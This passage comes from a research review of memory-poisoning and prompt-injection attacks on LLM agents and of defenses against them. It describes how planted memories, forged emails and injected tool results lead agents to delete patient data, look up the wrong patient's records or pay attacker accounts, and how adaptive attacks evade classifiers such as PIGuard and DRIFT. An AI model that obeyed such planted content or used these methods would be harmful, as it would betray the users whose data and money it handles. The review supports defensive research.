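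Results for the rival attacks offer a rough substitute. With one of the embedders, an earlier attack called BadChain achieved full retrieval on the question-answering agent in less than 3% of cases, yet its impact was about 45%. In some of those cases the agent may have retrieved a mix of planted and genuine entries, but a large part of the 45% is probably ordinary error. AgentPoison's impact in the same setups was 71% to 73%, which suggests that the poisoning added about 27 points.

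The health-records agent shows the opposite pattern. In one setup it produced the target action in only 7.7% of cases but had an impact of 68.9%. Here the target action is a sentence in the agent's reasoning about deleting a patient's data, and the impact is the delete command itself, so the agent may have copied the command without writing the sentence. Ordinary error probably doesn't explain the result, because two rival attacks, AutoDAN and a method called CPA, had an impact below 9% in the same setup. AgentPoison clearly works, but 62.6% is not the rate at which poisoned memory caused harm. Later papers still repeat the number, including *SMSR* (2026), which presents it as the end-to-end attack success rate.

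### What the attacker needs

The write access that AgentPoison assumes is plausible if the agent relies on pages anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, but much less plausible for a private assistant. The trigger must also appear in the user's request, and an innocent user has no reason to type it. The attacker would therefore have to be the user, alter the request on its way to the agent, or find a trigger people use naturally.

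To search for a trigger, the attacker also needs white-box access to an embedder, though not necessarily the victim's. Triggers made on one embedder often worked on others, including an OpenAI model available only through its public interface. They transferred best between embedders with similar training.

Chen and colleagues tried two defenses, but neither helped much on the driving and question-answering agents. The attack's impact was 47.2% and 61.2%, respectively, with a perplexity filter, and 50.0% and 62.0% when a language model rephrased each request. Rephrasing cut the impact to 17.0% on the health-records agent, whose defense results appear only in the appendix. The trigger for that agent was only two tokens long, so rephrasing could easily have removed it.

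### Poisoning memory from outside

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes the need for write access to the memory and for a trigger. It assumes the attacker is one of many users who share the agent's memory. For example, the attacker asks ordinary questions about a patient and falsely adds that the patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and stores the exchange. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the added text until the stored question looks normal but the false reasoning remains. When a doctor later asks about the patient, the agent retrieves these records and looks up the wrong patient's data.

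Across three types of agent, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a poisoned record. Afterward, 76.8% of the victims' questions led to the false reasoning. As the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% on another database and a shopping agent.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper drop. MINJA succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini with an empty memory, but only about 7% of the time when the memory held six genuine entries. Two of those six concerned the targeted patient, whereas Dong and colleagues had used harmless queries about other subjects. Relevant entries compete with the poison for retrieval, so they probably protect better than a large but unrelated memory. The retest covered a single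 pair of patients, and success rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three.

Strangers can attack a personal assistant through the email it reads, even if they don't share its memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies an attacker who only sends a message or a calendar invitation, much like the false notice of a new account number in the household example. Across five memory designs, agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. A language model told to look for injected instructions caught 85% of the messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

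*MemoryDojo* compares five memory systems after an attacker adds text to a single tool result. Its 155 test sequences contain between 3 and 60 tasks each. The benchmark records whether the poisoned text enters memory, how often the agent retrieves it in later tasks, and how often the agent then does what the attacker wanted. A second version of the attack uses a language model to revise the text for each memory system, using results from a separate test environment. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model.

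| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks hijacked | Hijacked, revised poison | Hijacked, memory already full of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

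Whether a system stores the poison is a poor measure of the danger. Graphiti kept the poison almost every time, but it retrieves short facts about how things are related, and these often leave out the malicious instruction. Letta was the most vulnerable system after revision but the safest when about 50 earlier conversations filled its memory. That last test also mixed different kinds of tasks, so the earlier conversations don't account for the whole decline. Low success rates per task can still add up, and with Memora the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of these long sequences.

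The poison also spread, because an agent that followed the instruction saved a record of doing so and later retrieved that record as a precedent. With the revised poison, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included such records, so deleting the original email from memory would often leave the attack in place.

### Defending memory

One defense, A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory suggests and rejects the memories that disagree with the rest. *MAFIA* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard flagged 72% to 81% of retrieved poison but also 41% to 48% of harmless records. The comparison also fails when planted entries agree with each other and outnumber the genuine ones, according to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026). The AgentPoison attack is designed to create this situation, since it counts retrieval as a success only when all the results are planted.

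Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried scoring each new memory for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were poisoned. Torres and colleagues had better results with a defense that screens memories both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. The strictest version cut average attack success below 12% on three of four models, with little loss of utility. Torres and colleagues didn't test the defense against adaptive attacks.

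Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, give more weight to where a claim came from than to how it reads. They rank claims by how far they can direct the agent, from a plain description up to a permission. A claim can never count for more than its source allows:

$$\text{effective level}=\min(\text{kind of claim},\;\text{authority of its source})$$

An email has only enough authority to support a description, so the assistant can report that an email gave a new account number but can't treat the number as the user's instruction. If the number appears only in that memory, the system blocks payments to it. The same rule would block a genuine change of account until the user confirmed it.

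On a benchmark of poisoned memories, attacks succeeded in 11% to 50% of cases without a defense, depending on the model, and in 2% to 6% with SAFE-Mem. Agents using SAFE-Mem still recalled at least 83% of what users had asked them to remember. A stricter defense, TMA-NM, reduced attacks about as much, but recall fell below 10%. The comparison also included one component of DRIFT, the defense that Xiao helped create. This component removes injected instructions from what the agent reads, so it doesn't catch a false account number, which isn't an instruction. With this component, attacks still succeeded in 11% to 40% of cases.

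## Prompt injection defenses and how they fare in realistic tests

Most prompt injections are meant to take effect during the task in which the agent reads them, whereas a poisoned memory can take effect months later. According to Ma and colleagues' review of earlier attacks, Xiaogeng Liu, Xiao and colleagues extended GCG's gradient search to prompt injection in 2024, looking for universal strings that would hijack many different requests. The search needs a model's weights, so an attacker can't run it directly on a commercial agent. Some of the group's defenses check the text an agent reads, while others check the steps it takes or where the details of each action came from.

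### PIGuard and the problem of suspicious words

PIGuard is a small language model that labels a text as safe or as an injection before the agent sees it. Li and Liu (2024) described it under its earlier name in *InjecGuard*, and the team presented it as PIGuard at ACL, a leading language technology conference, in 2025. PIGuard takes about 15 milliseconds to classify a text, while GPT-4o takes nearly eight seconds.

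Li and Liu were mainly worried about over-defense. Earlier classifiers had learned to react to words common in attacks, so they could flag a programmer for asking whether to ignore a warning. To measure this, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing such words. The best open classifier, from ProtectAI, recognized 57% of them as harmless, while Meta's PromptGuard recognized less than 1%.

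To fix this, Li and Liu first trained a classifier in the usual way, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the classifier from scratch with these sentences included. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%. Continuing the earlier training with the new sentences raised it only to 68%. The finished classifier also caught 77% of attacks.

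PIGuard's NotInject score is probably inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the extra training sentences in much the same way. NotInject also tests only harmless uses of suspicious words. Real instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as the power company's request to log in, are harder to classify.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) presents a defense that limits what an agent may do rather than trying to recognize attacks. The defense splits the agent into a planner, a language model that chooses each step, and an executor that carries out the steps. A monitor labels all data as trusted or untrusted and lets only trusted data reach the planner.

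The labels follow the data. In one test, the agent appended a medical file from an outside database to the user's clinical notes, then had to email the result to a doctor. The outside file contained an instruction to send everything to an attacker. The monitor labeled the combined file untrusted, so the instruction never reached the planner. The planner could still use the file without opening it, by referring to it as the output of an earlier step.

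On InjecAgent, another team's benchmark, the overall attack success rate against ordinary agents ranged from 1% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the injection included extra wording to strengthen it. No attacks succeeded against the new design. That follows almost directly from the setup, because Wu and colleagues labeled every tool result in the test untrusted. They measured utility on separate, mostly short tasks, and the new agent usually did about as well as an ordinary one. These experiments don't show what happens when the planner needs information it isn't allowed to read. The guarantee also covers the plan but not the data, so a forged bill could still put the wrong account number into a payment the user requested.

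CaMeL, which appeared the following year, is similarly strict. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything else, and the agent must then follow that program.

### One bill payment through DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense designed to let an agent's plan change while preventing attackers from changing it. The defense has a planner, a validator and an isolator.

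1. Before the agent reads any email, the planner lists the expected tool calls: search the inbox, open the bill, send the payment. It also writes a checklist for the details of each call, such as that the amount and the account must come from the power company's bill.
2. The search turns up the bill, along with a stranger's email telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. The isolator, a language model that compares each tool result with the user's request, removes the conflicting order before the agent sees it.
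3. The bill says that the amount due is in a separate file. Opening that file isn't in the plan, but it changes nothing, so the validator allows it.
4. If the isolator had missed the stranger's order and the agent tried to forward the inbox, the validator would ask a language model whether this step still served the user's request. If the answer was no, DRIFT would ask the user. In the experiments, such a question counted as a refusal.
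5. When the agent calls the payment tool, the validator compares the amount and account with the checklist.

A fake bill could be harder to stop because it might contain no instructions for the isolator to remove, and the checklist itself requires the agent to take the account number from the bill.

Li and colleagues tested DRIFT on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated bank, workplace chat, travel service and office. They added DRIFT's parts one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

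| Defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three parts | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but reduced the agent's utility by about a third. Adding the validator restored most of the lost utility but allowed a few more attacks, most of which the isolator then stopped. The team's project page, *DRIFT*, lists slightly different results for the full system, with 58.5% utility and a 1.3% attack success rate.

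### ROPE and the origin of an account number

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, deal with the fake bill by checking where sensitive details came from. A detail such as a payee's account can come from the user's request, from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, or from the user's own protected records, such as a bank's list of past payments. For each task, a language model reads the request and decides which of these origins are acceptable for each detail. It never sees the emails or web pages that could contain an injection. From then on ordinary code does the checking. Under a rule $m$, the values it accepts at step $t$ are

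$$V_t(m)=\bigcup_{a\in A(m)}\;\bigcup_{c\in C_t(a)} W(c)$$

where $A(m)$ is the set of origins that the rule accepts, $C_t(a)$ is the set of texts received so far from origin $a$, and $W(c)$ is the set of values that appear whole in text $c$. The unions pool the values from all the accepted texts. "Whole" means that account 1234 doesn't count as present in a text that mentions account 91234.

If the user asks the assistant to pay the bill that the power company emailed, ROPE can accept an account number from an email whose sender the mail system has verified, but it rejects a number that appears only in a fake email. Rewording the fake doesn't get the number accepted, because ROPE's code never interprets the text. Ma and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the platform labels senders truthfully, though real platforms vary in how much sender information they record and pass on. Their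 guarantee about origins also requires a complete list of the details that could cause harm.

The check can also block legitimate payments. In one test, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the downloaded bill, which ROPE couldn't trace to an authenticated sender, so it blocked the payment. In runs without attacks, ROPE blocked a call in 96 of the failed tasks, and in 83 of these, as with the bill, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

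ROPE is weakest against attacks that do harm through free text. Of the 51 fixed attacks that got past it, 23 needed only a misleading sentence in the agent's reply to the user. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to someone the user had asked the agent to contact.

### AgentDyn and tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo is a poor test of whether strict defenses are usable, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in Li and colleagues' AgentDyn require this. They cover shopping, software repositories and daily errands, and take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may hold a large transfer and tell the agent to fetch a one-time code from the user's inbox.

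The team paired the tasks with attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. All but the last two rows below use GPT-4o. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow the user and ignore instructions in outside data.

| Agent and defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defense | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o with PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
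| GPT-4o with DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

PIGuard often misclassified helpful instructions as attacks, even though it was trained to avoid such false positives. With its validator, DRIFT could complete some tasks that CaMeL's fixed program could not, but it still depended too much on its first plan.

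Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table. It is more than five times as good at errands as its base model. Learning to ignore injections shouldn't by itself produce such a large gain, so the extra training may also have improved its use of tools. Attack success fell by only three points, but the base model was so bad at these tasks that it may also have failed to carry out some of the attackers' instructions.

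Two features of the test limit how well it predicts real use. The main attack was static, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. They also told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation. A real user could approve an unexpected step that DRIFT would otherwise block, so DRIFT might do better than 30% in practice, though with more interruptions.

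ROPE later did much better than DRIFT on the same tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, utility was 46.7% without a defense, 36.7% with ROPE and 18.3% with DRIFT, and only 0.3% of attacks got past ROPE. However, ROPE used Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the agent it was protecting, to read the user's request. When Ma and colleagues used cheaper models instead, utility fell to 20–23%, and attack success reached 5.8% with one of them. Preventing the cheaper models from loosening any default rule brought attack success back to zero but lowered utility further.

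### AutoDojo and attacks that adapt

AutoDojo uses a language model to revise an injection repeatedly, based on how often earlier versions succeeded. On AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini, this raised attack success from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success against PIGuard reached only 4.6%. Ma and colleagues cite *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, a 2026 paper that Xiao co-wrote, as evidence that defenses often react to superficial features of an attack instead of its intent.

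DRIFT's designers had run their own adaptive tests, in which attack success rose only to about 2%. They had aimed those attacks only at the isolator, and the automated version optimized its injections on just a few cases. DRIFT also did worse when Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to evaluate ROPE on AgentDyn. With Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, attack success rose from 7.1% to 28.5% against DRIFT but barely changed against ROPE.

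In the AutoDojo tests, DRIFT also lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility by 18 points on the banking, chat and travel tasks, where DRIFT's designers had reported no loss. The two teams may have set up the undefended agent differently.

AutoDojo's other main finding is that attacks succeeded more often when the user left more of the task to outside content. Some requests name the action and every detail, such as a new home address. Others name the action but leave a detail to a document, such as the amount on a bill. A third kind tells the agent to do whatever a to-do list or email says. Without a defense, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases with fully specified requests, 63.9% with a missing detail and 87.5% when the user left the action itself open. The 87.5% figure rests on only about six different user tasks, but the same ordering appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

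This difference remained with PIGuard. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% when the request left the action open. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, an injection can pass as one more item, so a classifier has little to detect. DRIFT, ROPE and Progent (another team's system for controlling access to tools) kept attack success at or below 11% for all three kinds of request.

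Xiao also co-authored DTap, a 2026 platform with more than fifty simulated environments modeled on services such as PayPal and Google Workspace. It has its own automated attacker, which Ma and colleagues say focuses on the agent software rather than on defenses a company might add.

### Training the model or limiting the system

Li and colleagues conclude from AgentDyn that training the model may be the more practical defense. In AutoDojo, system-level limits were generally the most effective defense against attackers who adapted. The two findings are compatible because AutoDojo didn't test Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and AgentDyn tested it only against fixed attacks.

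Results from newer commercial models strengthen the case for training as a defense. On AgentDyn with no added defense, the standard fixed attack succeeded 0.4% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues suspect that developers had trained such models on well-known attack templates. When the team wrote new attacks by hand for each scenario, the rates rose only to 2.1%, 3.0% and 5.6%.

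Adding DRIFT to these models lowered attack success by a few percentage points, to near zero, but it also reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's utility from 71.7% to 28.3% and GPT-5.1's from 61.7% to 1.7%.

These low rates are still not proof of safety. A handful of handwritten attacks is a much weaker test than a long automated search, and an attacker who can send hundreds of emails doesn't need a high success rate. Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues, an independent team, in which attackers with large computing budgets and full knowledge of the defenses got past many published ones more than 90% of the time. The three commercial models also date from 2025, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the models companies sell in late 2026.

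ROPE's results suggest that system-level limits can reduce utility far less than DRIFT's do. But Ma and colleagues tested it on older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where fixed attacks succeed much more often. On a model that already resists most injections, ROPE would prevent fewer successful attacks while still refusing some legitimate bills. Its strongest advantage there would be against attackers who adapt, so the most useful next test would pair such a model with adaptive attackers.

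### The group's advice for deployed agents

Ma and colleagues want developers to test defenses against attackers who adapt, to report utility alongside attack success, and to break the results down by how much the user delegates. The last point also applies to users, since a defense has very little to check when they write "do what this email asks" and more when they name the payee.

But users delegate because they don't want to spell everything out. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper by a mostly NVIDIA team that includes Xiao. The team accepts that a useful agent must be able to change both its plan and its permissions during a task. They use CaMeL's payment rule in AgentDojo to show why a fixed rule can be both too strict and too loose. The rule requires the recipient to come from the user, so it blocks payment of a bill whose payee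 appears only in the invoice. But it doesn't check where the amount came from. If a user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers, a false price on a web page could make the agent send too much.

Xiang and colleagues recommend ordinary code wherever developers can write a clear rule. Where a decision needs a language model, they would give it a narrow question and structured information, such as a proposed change to the plan, but not the raw email. They think DRIFT follows this approach only partly, since an attacker might still influence the sequence of steps that its validator judges.

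In one of their proposals, the agent lists the instructions it intends to follow before obeying any of them. The system traces each one to its source and can then block those from outside or ask the user about them. This could also help determine whether an agent that has found an injection in a document should keep trusting the rest of it, which better model training does not settle.

Some decisions would need a person even if the model were perfect. Only the user can decide which emails are urgent, or whether an assistant may run code that a stranger posted in a bug report. Constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so Xiang and colleagues suggest asking more at the start and learning the user's preferences over time. During setup, the household assistant could ask which accounts it may pay, and after that ask only when a bill lists a new account.
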